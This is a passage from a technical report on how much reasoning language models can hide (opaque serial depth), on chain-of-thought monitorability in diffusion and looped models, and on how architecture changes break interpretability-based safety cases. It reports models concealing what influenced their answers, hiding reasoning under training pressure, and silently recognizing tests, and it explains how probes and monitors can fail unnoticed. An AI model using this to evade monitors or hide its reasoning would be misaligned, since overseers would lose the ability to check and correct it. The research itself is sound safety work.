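| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. It rises only from 4,450 at 1,024 tokens to 4,490 at 32,768. Each step is as small as one addition, so a bound in the thousands doesn't mean that a model can perform thousands of steps of reasoning without writing them out. The bound is more useful for comparing designs.

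### Recurrent models, latent reasoning and experts

The table shows how the bound grows in several designs. L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens, and C the number of reasoning steps before the answer.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | C L (log T + log D) |
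| Model with a permanent memory that people can't interpret | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

A model that reasons in vectors, such as Meta's COCONUT, feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If people can't interpret these vectors, 1,000 reasoning steps have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass.

The bound for recurrent networks is too pessimistic for Mamba. In simplified form, Mamba updates each number s in its state by

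s_t = a_t s_{t−1} + b_t

where a_t and b_t depend on the current token but not on the state. Two updates in a row give

s_2 = a_2 a_1 s_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

which has the same form as one update. A circuit can therefore merge the updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover 1,024 tokens in ten rounds. For this reason, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, consider Mamba only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. This shortcut generally doesn't work for older recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which apply a nonlinear function between updates. Replacing attention therefore doesn't by itself defeat the argument from bounded depth.

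The results for mixture-of-experts models are weak evidence that experts reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes bounds on depth automatically, although it overestimates the Gemma 3 depths by about 28%. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that experts probably reduce depth. But the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma had 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, so the difference in layers accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. The models also differed in width and text length.

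Engels and colleagues used the same program and got the opposite result. It gave a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger version without experts. They explain that the program counts the sorting of tokens by expert, but this sorting only makes the computation more efficient and adds no real depth. An expert block needs about as many sequential steps as an ordinary feed-forward block, so the depth of these models depends mainly on how many layers developers give them.

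### A definition based on how the model was built

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which steps are interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the safety organization Redwood Research, propose a fixed rule. A step counts as interpretable if it meets three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that step.
- Virtually all the possible outputs got their meaning from that pre-training or have a meaning that people can understand, such as a marker for the end of a text.
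- Developers have not altered the model to treat these outputs as a different kind of data.

The rule also excludes any step that training passes gradients through, because the gradients could turn that step's output into a code useful only to the next layer. Developers can apply the rule before training starts, and Sheffield and colleagues want them to report the result. But ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the measured depth, even if the chain of thought becomes unreadable.

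The two approaches differ on models that pass on a weighted mixture of several token embeddings instead of one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the mixture interpretable because it consists of known tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never received such mixtures in pre-training. Both groups count LLaDA, which passes only tokens between its diffusion steps, as having the depth of a single pass.

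They also count operations differently. Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, so a circuit can merge several of the earlier steps into one. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490, although the model is the same. Depths are therefore comparable only within one definition. For a standard transformer, they estimate

depth ≈ L (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

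where d is the width, S is the length of the text and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 4,096 tokens, this gives 2,464. Doubling the width adds only 128, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

A high step count doesn't always mean more room for hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly normalizes small tables of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps over its 61 layers. These steps have no learned parameters and couldn't support much reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in their measure.

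### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4. It fills a block of 256 tokens over as many as 48 passes, then starts on the next block. Between passes it keeps both the current tokens and a vector for each position:

s = Σ_v p(v) e_v

Here p(v) is the probability of token v at that position and e_v is its embedding. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times that of "dog". The vector can therefore represent several options at once without the model outputting them as text.

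If people can't interpret these vectors, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can interpret them, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The higher figure is for all 48 passes, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

To see which figure was more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors to tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over all other tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then used 800 user prompts to check what the tokens above the threshold were. Even in the first passes, more than 85% matched or resembled the final token at the same position or at one up to ten positions away.

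This is good evidence that the vectors mostly contain guesses about the final text, but weaker evidence that people can interpret everything in them. The categories were broad, since a token counted as similar if it was among the 50 nearest neighbors of a final token. The remaining tokens also kept their exact probabilities, which could carry information that a list of words would not. DiffusionGemma still has high depth under Sheffield and colleagues' rule.

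Engels and colleagues also compared how well a monitor could detect what influenced the two models' answers. Some tests added a hint to the question, and others checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a theorem needed for the solution. They found the models similarly monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes monitoring harder. However, only six of the 12 datasets allowed a comparison. The answers also extended over many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes its tokens. Reasoning within a single block could be harder to monitor.

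Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and replace the final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it. The 3 was a necessary step in the computation but was missing from the final text, so a monitor would have needed the intermediate passes to find it.

### Looped models

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, studied two looped models from the Ouro family. Researchers can change the number of loops in these models after training. The smaller model has 24 layers, so its effective depth is 96 layers at the default of four loops and 192 at eight. The larger has 48 layers, so its effective depth is 192 layers at four loops and 384 at eight.

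They used eight sets of questions and added either the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, or a condition that the model should take into account. A second language model then judged whether the chain of thought revealed that this information had influenced the answer. The score for each question is

min(F / R, 1), with R = (P_with − P_without) / P_with

where P_with and P_without are the success rates with and without the added information, and F is the share of successful attempts that the monitor flagged. Suppose a model succeeds in all four attempts with a hint but in only one of four without it. At least three quarters of its successes are then due to the hint, so R is 0.75. If the monitor flags two of the four, the score is 0.5/0.75, or 67%.

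The table gives average scores when the prompt told the model to conceal the influence of the added information.

| Questions | 1.4B, 4 loops | 1.4B, 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| Health | 39.4 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 32.9 |
| All eight sets | 63.4 | 57.5 | 64.3 | 59.6 |

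Monitorability fell on logic, science and engineering in both models, but it rose by 20 points on health in the smaller one. The decline was not steady, since the larger model scored higher on all three declining sets at six loops than at four. Without the instruction to conceal, the overall averages fell by at most 2.3 points, but scores on science still fell by 16 to 17 points in both models, which suggests that the effect is not limited to deliberate concealment.

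Neither lower accuracy nor shorter chains of thought explained the declines. But Ouro runs four loops by default, and running eight may change its behavior for reasons unrelated to depth. Training otherwise identical models with different numbers of loops would be a better test.

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with six models without loops. Under ordinary instructions, Nanbeige had the highest average score, 81.4%, while the others scored between 66.1% and 76.9%. The models differed in training data and ability, so the comparison shows only that a looped model can be as monitorable as many ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 study by Kuhn and colleagues, which found that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary models in one setting.

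Greater hidden depth has reduced monitorability in some experiments, but not consistently. Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning a model could hide, but a model may use little of that capacity. The tested models were fairly small, so the results may not hold for larger models with more training in using the extra depth.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers it a significant drawback that latent-reasoning designs make models harder to monitor, at least until interpretability tools provide insight similar to that from a readable chain of thought. One possible substitute is to probe the activations between loops. Fatima tried this in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, on a looped model with 2.3 million parameters trained by reinforcement learning on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop had a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but so did probes on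 the input embeddings alone. The probes may only have detected the leak in the input, so their success is not evidence that they revealed hidden reasoning.

### Changing the training without changing the depth

Reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought less informative even if the architecture stays the same, because it typically rewards the final answer whether or not a person can follow the text that led to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pre-training still shapes the chain of thought more than reinforcement learning does, but they warn that this could change if developers use much more reinforcement learning.

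Rewarding short answers puts more direct pressure on models to leave out explanation. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and each written token subtracts 0.001 points. Leaving out 200 tokens of explanation avoids a 0.2-point penalty, so it raises the average reward as long as accuracy falls by less than 20 percentage points. A 2026 study by Little, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that length penalties make chains of thought less monitorable. This fits OpenAI's finding that models with longer chains of thought tend to be more monitorable.

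Developers can also penalize signs of misbehavior in the chain of thought. The model can then avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer mentioning what it does. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* reports that models learned to hide their reasoning in some earlier experiments, while their text stayed legible in others. The effect therefore depends on what the training rewards. None of these changes affects opaque serial depth, so two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how easily they can be monitored.

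OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause is unclear but that greater depth may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra could therefore be moderately deeper than the models released between the two, but a change in training could also explain why its chain of thought is harder to monitor.

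## How fast architectures and training recipes change

A finding about one part of a model can become outdated as soon as developers replace that part, even if they still call the model a transformer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, calls it a transformer, although its developers changed the attention, residual connections and optimizer.

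Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* describes 111 released models, starting with GPT-2 XL in 2019. His *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) lists later additions up to October 2026. The table below draws on both and on developers' reports. Where the changelog is the only source, the table gives the month Raschka added the model, which can be later than its release. "Large" means at least 100 billion parameters.

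| Part of the model | Change | Released examples | Reach by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention range | Some layers attend only to nearby or selected tokens | Gemma 3 (March 2025), gpt-oss (August 2025), DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | Large deployed models |
| Attention output | Gates | Qwen3-Next (September 2025), Trinity Large (January 2026), Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Large deployed models |
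| Softmax | Learned sink term | gpt-oss (August 2025), DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | Large deployed models |
| Sequence layers | Linear attention or state-space layers replace most attention | Jamba (2024), Qwen3-Next (September 2025), Nemotron 3 Super (March 2026), Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Large deployed models |
| Feed-forward blocks | Mixture of experts | Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023), DeepSeek V3 (December 2024), Llama 4 (April 2025) | Common in large open models |
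| Residual connections | Parallel streams or learned mixing across layers | DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026), Kimi K3 (July 2026), GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026) | Large deployed models |
| Tokenizer | Bytes instead of subwords | Bolmo (2025) | Mostly research |
| Order of generation | Diffusion | DiffusionGemma (June 2026) | Released beside an ordinary version |
| Depth | Looped layers | Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026), Ouro-Thinking 2.6B (September 2026) | Small released models |

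### Attention

Attention has changed more often than any other part of the transformer. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, had softmax attention in all 61 layers. Its successor K3, announced a year later (Kimi, 2026), has it in only 24 of 93. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro came out 100 days after K3's weights and changed those 24 layers so that each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions instead of the whole text.

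The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which stores earlier tokens in a matrix S of fixed size. For each new token with key k and value v, the layer first lets the old contents fade, which gives S′, and then corrects them:

S_new = S′ + β (v − S′k) kᵀ

S′k is the value the state currently returns for this key, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose values are single numbers, k has length 1 and β is 1. If the state returns 3 and the new value is 5, the layer adds 2, so the next lookup with this key returns 5. Plain linear attention would add the whole 5 and return 8.

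This layer has spread quickly. GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 of them and 11 layers with sparse attention, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. The developer's documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes the model as the first open frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Kimi Delta Attention gave a loss about 0.02 lower than Gated DeltaNet, the layer used in Qwen3-Next. Nvidia's Nemotron models use Mamba-2 layers instead. Nemotron 3 Super has 40 of them and only 8 attention layers.

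Other developers have moved in the opposite direction. Mistral dropped local attention from one of its models in March 2025. MiniMax returned to full attention with its M2 model that October, the same month that Moonshot released its first model with Kimi Delta Attention.

Attention gates spread quickly too. Qiu and colleagues published their results on gated attention in May 2025, and Qwen3-Next used it four months later. The gate slowed their models by less than 2%, so speed was little obstacle to adopting it.

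DeepSeek-V4 instead has a learned sink, which is an extra term in the softmax denominator. This is like the proposal that adds 1, but each head learns the size of its own term. The model may need this term more than earlier ones did, because it uses one vector as both key and value and normalizes it just before attention. An ordinary sink has a value vector close to zero, and normalization makes such a vector difficult to produce. Many of these key-value vectors also summarize several tokens, so an attention map no longer has one weight per token.

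*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further redesign less than five months after V4. The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from layer 20, so most tokens in a long prompt can skip those upper layers. A probe designed for layer 30 would have no activations to read for the tokens that skip it.

### Experts, tokenizers, diffusion and loops

Mixture-of-experts designs have been more stable. DeepSeek-V4 keeps V3's expert design with small adjustments, and Raschka calls Mistral Large 3 a near-clone of V3. Developers still release dense models, such as Gemma 4 31B. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, one of the adjustments is that the token's ID alone determines which experts process it. This could matter for unusual token splits, because splitting a word differently sends it to different weights from the start.

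Tokenizers have changed mainly in vocabulary size. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 both have 262,144 entries, while Qwen went from about 151,000 in Qwen3 to 248,320 in Qwen3.6. Raschka's changelog describes none of the models added between March and October 2026 as byte-level.

According to Engels and colleagues, DiffusionGemma uses the same underlying transformer as Gemma 4, except for attention in both directions and a small network for the vectors passed between steps. They warn that their findings on transparency depend on such design choices and may not hold for later diffusion models. The looped models in the table have about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models.

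### Training recipes

Developers can change the training recipe without changing the architecture. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture, 25 days later. The main difference was that DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning for reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced with o1 in 2024. This use of reinforcement learning is the largest recent change in training recipes, since in 2023 developers mostly used it to make models match human preferences.

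In DeepSeek's method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to

a_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets a score of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Nothing in this formula requires the text before the answer to be readable.

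For V4, DeepSeek used this method to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model to imitate them on text that the single model had written itself. At each position the training minimizes

Σ_v p_S(v) log(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to token v. The formula compares only outputs, so the student can match a specialist's refusals without learning the same internal direction.

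Optimizers and number formats have also changed. DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon but kept AdamW, a version of Adam, for the embedding and unembedding matrices. The usual traces of glitch tokens in those matrices could therefore persist even if special coordinates elsewhere in the model became weaker. From supervised fine-tuning onward, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to run with four-bit weights and eight-bit activations.

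The architecture can also change while the training algorithms stay the same. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports "no algorithmic innovation" in post-training and attributes the substantive changes to the data. It also describes an exponential penalty on tokens to control how long the model reasons. Length penalties can make a chain of thought less informative, so a different penalty setting could affect monitoring even if the algorithm stays the same.

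Less is publicly known about training recipes than about architectures. Anyone can inspect the layers of an open-weight model, but most developers don't publish their training data, and two models whose training methods fit the same short description can differ greatly in what they learned to refuse.

### Converting a trained transformer

A new architecture doesn't always mean new representations. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, turned trained Qwen3 transformers with 8 to 32 billion parameters into hybrids. They did so in four steps:

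1. They chose which attention layers to replace with state-space layers.
2. They copied the embeddings, feed-forward blocks, normalization, output matrix and remaining attention layers unchanged, and used the old attention weights to initialize the new layers.
3. They trained each new layer to match the output of the attention layer it replaced.
4. They trained the whole model to predict the next token.

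The old weights are useful because the two kinds of layer are mathematically related. Without the softmax, an attention head with query q outputs Σ_i (k_i · q) v_i. A recurrent layer gets the same result by computing S q, where S is the running sum of the matrices v_i k_iᵀ. Its query, key and value projections can therefore start from the attention head's weights.

The 8-billion-parameter hybrid needed fewer than 150 billion training tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the original Qwen3. The best 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 3.8 percentage points higher on reasoning benchmarks than the original transformer. The transformer scored within about 1% of the hybrid after the same post-training, so much of the gain came from the additional training.

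If the third step worked perfectly, every later block would receive the same input as before, and existing probes and steering vectors would still work. In practice the match is approximate, and the fourth step can move the representations further. Benchmark scores don't measure how far they moved. Researchers could check by testing a refusal direction from the original model in the hybrid after each step, without re-estimating it. The safety behavior would need a separate test, since refusals can weaken even if the direction still works.

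Developers may also be able to change the residual connections in a trained model. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) proposes a new way to connect layers and reports that developers can add it to existing models through fine-tuning. But DeepSeek trained the largest redesigns in the table from scratch, V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, so neither inherited its representations from an older model's weights.

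### What closed developers don't publish

Little is publicly known about the architectures of the strongest models, because their developers publish few details. Kimi acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders don't know whether either of those models uses gates, linear attention or parallel residual streams. Raschka describes xAI's publication of Grok 2.5 in August 2025 as a "rare production-model release". OpenAI published gpt-oss the same month, but the company's commercial models may have a different design.

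This gap could bias the record in either direction. Closed developers may have adopted some of these changes years earlier, or tested and rejected them. Open-weight developers also have their own reasons to favor efficient attention, since many of their users run the models on limited hardware. Raschka's selection may add to the bias, because a model with an unusual design is more interesting to include than another standard one.

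The gap matters less for findings from academic research, because outside researchers mostly study open-weight models. When a claim is about a closed model, only the model's developer can check whether the part in question still exists.

### Why residual connections were hard to forecast

Forecasts based on the table could be wrong, including the forecast that findings about the residual stream will outlast findings about attention. Residual connections illustrate the risk. The 2017 transformer added each block's output to a running sum, and the well-known models of the next eight years did the same. Some models, such as OLMo 2 in 2024, placed the normalization elsewhere but kept the sum. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, written after MiniMax-M2 came out in October 2025, still described models based on the classic transformer as state of the art.

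A simple way to forecast from such a history is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in n years, the rule gives it a probability of

1 / (n + 2)

in the next year. For the eight years from 2018 to 2025, that is 10%. Yet between April and August 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all released models with altered residual connections.

A single surprise doesn't refute a 10% forecast. The larger problem is that the rule treats every year alike. The old design had lasted eight years partly because its main rival had a technical flaw, so that record was no longer a good guide once the flaw was fixed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training with ordinary hyper-connections, the rival design, often became unstable when many layers were stacked. If mixing amplifies a signal by 5% at each of 100 blocks, the signal ends up about 130 times as large. *mHC* (2025) presented a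 constraint that prevents such growth, and DeepSeek released V4 about four months later.

The rule also treats events as independent, but developers copy each other. GLM-5.3-Flash uses the same kind of parallel streams as DeepSeek-V4, so one successful release made the next more likely. Kimi K3 took a different approach, in which each block's input is a weighted average of earlier outputs,

x = Σ_i a_i b_i

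where b_i summarizes an earlier group of layers and the weights a_i add up to one. An ordinary residual stream gives every earlier output a weight of one. Raschka reports that the change made training about 4% more expensive and running the model about 2% more expensive, for a small but consistent improvement.

Residual connections may not keep changing at the rate of 2026. Developers could settle on one of the new designs for another decade, or return to the plain sum as MiniMax returned to full attention. Forecasters would learn more from asking whether an alternative already works in a large model, what it costs, and whether developers can add it to a trained model without retraining from scratch than from the past rate of change. A forecaster who asked these questions in January 2026 would have found the *mHC* paper and had good reason to give a probability well above 10%.

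## What this means for safety claims based on interpretability

Even if developers can't predict the next design change, they can work out which of their safety claims it would break. Such claims can form part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under this definition, a safety case applies to one system in one context, so a change to the system can invalidate it.

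### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe to detect deception and uses it to argue that a new model is honest. Written out, the argument is:

1. A signal in the activations tracks deception.
2. Researchers have validated the signal on known cases of deception.
3. The new model resembles the models in those cases.
4. The signal is absent in the new model.
5. Therefore, the new model is not deceptive.

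Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The signal could be present in every known case of deception while some other form never produces it. To make the argument valid, the developer must add that deception always produces the signal, which is much harder to show. Research on refusals gives reason to doubt that premise, since Llama 2 with its refusal direction removed still mostly gave safe answers when the system prompt contained safety guidelines.

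A more realistic conclusion is that deception is less probable when the probe finds nothing. If p is the probability of deception before the test, m is the share of deceptive models the probe misses, and f is the share of honest models it wrongly flags, then

P(deceptive | no alarm) = p m / (p m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With p = 0.1 and both error rates at 5%, a clean result lowers the probability of deception from 10% to 0.6%. If a design change makes the probe useless, so that it flags 5% of models whether or not they are deceptive, m rises to 0.95 and a clean result leaves the probability at 10%. The developer can't tell from the clean result alone which case applies.

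Usually the developer doesn't know whether the probe still works. If the chance that it does is 80%, the average miss rate is 23% and a clean result leaves a 2.6% probability of deception. Cutting the working probe's miss rate from 5% to 1% lowers that probability only to 2.3%. Confirming that the probe works on the new model would lower it to 0.6%, so under these assumptions the developer should test premise 3 before refining the probe.

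### Why some failures are silent

Different design changes break different premises, and only some of them cause an error message.

| Change | Premise that can fail | Visible in the monitor's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers replace the attention heads that a monitor reads | 1: the signal is no longer defined | Yes, the code stops |
| Attention gates | 1: a weak sink no longer means that a head is active | No |
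| Training for safe completions | 1: the refusal direction may have a different effect | No |
| New tokenizer | 3: the validation prompts now produce different token sequences | No |
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | 3: the direction may have moved | No |
| Several residual streams | 4: the signal may be in a stream that the monitor doesn't read | Usually not |

A probe can fail silently because it computes a weighted sum, which returns a number for any vector of the right length. Suppose deception used to produce an activation of 5 along the probe's direction, and the alarm goes off at 3. In a retrained model with 4,096 dimensions, the same information might lie along an unrelated direction with a cosine of 0.016 to the old one. The probe would return 0.08, and the alarm would stay off. If the developer had also changed the model's width, the vectors would no longer match in length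 and the program would stop, alerting the developer to the problem.

A broken probe is harder to notice when it misses misbehavior than when it raises false alarms. If it flagged 40% of ordinary conversations, someone would investigate within a day. But a monitor for rare misbehavior seldom flags anything even when it works, so staff have little reason to question one that has stopped working.

### Claims about one model, a family or the future

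A claim about one audited model covers that model's weights, its tokenizer and the software that runs it. The best evidence comes from tests on that model. Researchers can fine-tune copies of it to misbehave in known ways, check whether a probe detects the misbehavior, and test whether changing the signal it reads changes the behavior. If the probe detects all of 59 independent planted cases, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of such cases, because a probe that missed 5% would detect all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59). This result covers only planted cases, and misbehavior that arises in ordinary training may look different inside the model. Further fine-tuning produces a new model, so the developer then needs to run at least a smaller version of the same tests.

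A claim about a whole family of models needs to be tested on many models, and running thousands of prompts on one model doesn't help much. Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction on 13 chat models. Even if those were a random sample of the family and the finding held in all 13, up to 21% of the family could still be exceptions, at 95% confidence. The sample was not random, since most models from one developer share data and training methods. A proof can cover a whole family without sampling, as Ran-Milo's does for attention sinks, but only for models that meet its assumptions. It can also be unclear which models belong to the family, because developers now convert transformers into hybrids one layer at a time.

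A claim that a method will work on future models is a forecast. To test it fairly, researchers would have to write down the method and the standard for success before a new design appears, then apply the method without adjusting it to get a success. Each new design provides roughly one trial, so evidence accumulates slowly. Bosco and Srinivasan's transfer of refusal directions to Mamba and RWKV is a useful trial, although they developed parts of their method on the same models they reported results for. Researchers should also specify what they expect to last, because it is much safer to predict that they will be able to compute a new refusal direction than that the old vector will still work.

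### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

Anthropic has used evidence from model internals in its pre-release audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that the company applied to Claude Opus 4.6. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation h from the residual stream into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the difference between h and ĥ.

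This objective doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, so Sheffield and colleagues don't count text from a strongly optimized tool of this kind as an interpretable step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and checked their audit findings with other methods, such as varying the prompts.

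The tool revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused on ethical grounds, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that signs of this belief exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, although the model rarely mentioned being tested in most of them.

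These positive findings are easier to defend than a clean result would be. They hold even if the signal doesn't appear every time a model recognizes a test, and researchers could check each one in the model where they found it. The six evaluations that stayed at or below 5% are harder to interpret, because the model may not have suspected a test or the tool may have missed the suspicion.

The tool reads a residual stream, so researchers would have to choose its input in a model with several streams. It also starts from copies of the model under study, so each new model needs its own version. Making a new version takes computation, but researchers who follow the method can't accidentally apply last year's version to a new model.

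Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies a broader argument to the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment of a kind Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
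- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The specific training processes used for these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

The claim about earlier models is premise 3 in another form, and a new architecture or training recipe would weaken it. The alignment assessment should hold up better, since it examines the models under review. The four lines of evidence also have to be partly independent to justify moving from "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely". Suppose each would miss severe misalignment 30% of the time. If they are fully independent, all four miss it 0.8% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that a false shared assumption makes all four fail together, the figure rises to about 11%. Anthropic's list of limitations includes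 a possible shared cause of failure, which is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remained low, as set out in the August report. Anthropic had tested the new model before release, so it did not rely on the old report alone. The card also compared the model's capabilities with those of earlier models. Similar capabilities help in estimating how much harm a model could do, but they are weak evidence that probes or descriptions fitted to an earlier model still work.

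Anthropic expects to rely more on internal evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from the long-term aim of fully understanding models toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. These monitors would compensate for less readable reasoning, but safety claims based on them would again depend on all the premises about signals and resemblance.

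### How OpenAI uses internal evidence

OpenAI's main published methods for measuring alignment rely on model behavior. *How we measure alignment* describes three: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models during training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The company plans to make these searches a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

Behavioral tests also rely on an assumption of similarity, because a model may act differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

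OpenAI uses activation probes for a different purpose, to select what gets a closer look. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that classifiers inspect the activations at every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

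In October, OpenAI described how it guards against failures of the probes. It adjusts them to flag as many problems as possible, even if that means more false alarms, and sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to a second stage, a review by a language model. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*, it does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the second stage.

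The random sample is a good answer to silent failure because it doesn't depend on the probes at all. If a design change stopped them from detecting some kind of misbehavior, the chance of sampling at least one of n independent cases would be

1 − 0.95^n

The chance that the sample includes at least one case is 5% if there is a single case, 51% if there are 14 and 95% if there are 59. The sample should therefore reveal a common failure fairly quickly, provided the reviewer recognizes the problem, but it offers little protection against a single catastrophic act. That may be acceptable for ordinary traffic. Sending the most sensitive work directly to the second stage avoids relying on probes where an error would do the most harm.

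OpenAI doesn't yet claim that its safety cases are rigorous. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes its September 2026 guidelines, which call safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard. The guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, recommend tracking whether models recognize tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They also recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders so that training doesn't teach models to disguise it.

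### Safety cases based on written reasoning

A safety case can also rely on the model's chain of thought. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that the developer first show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, then show that a monitor can detect any dangerous capabilities that written reasoning makes possible.

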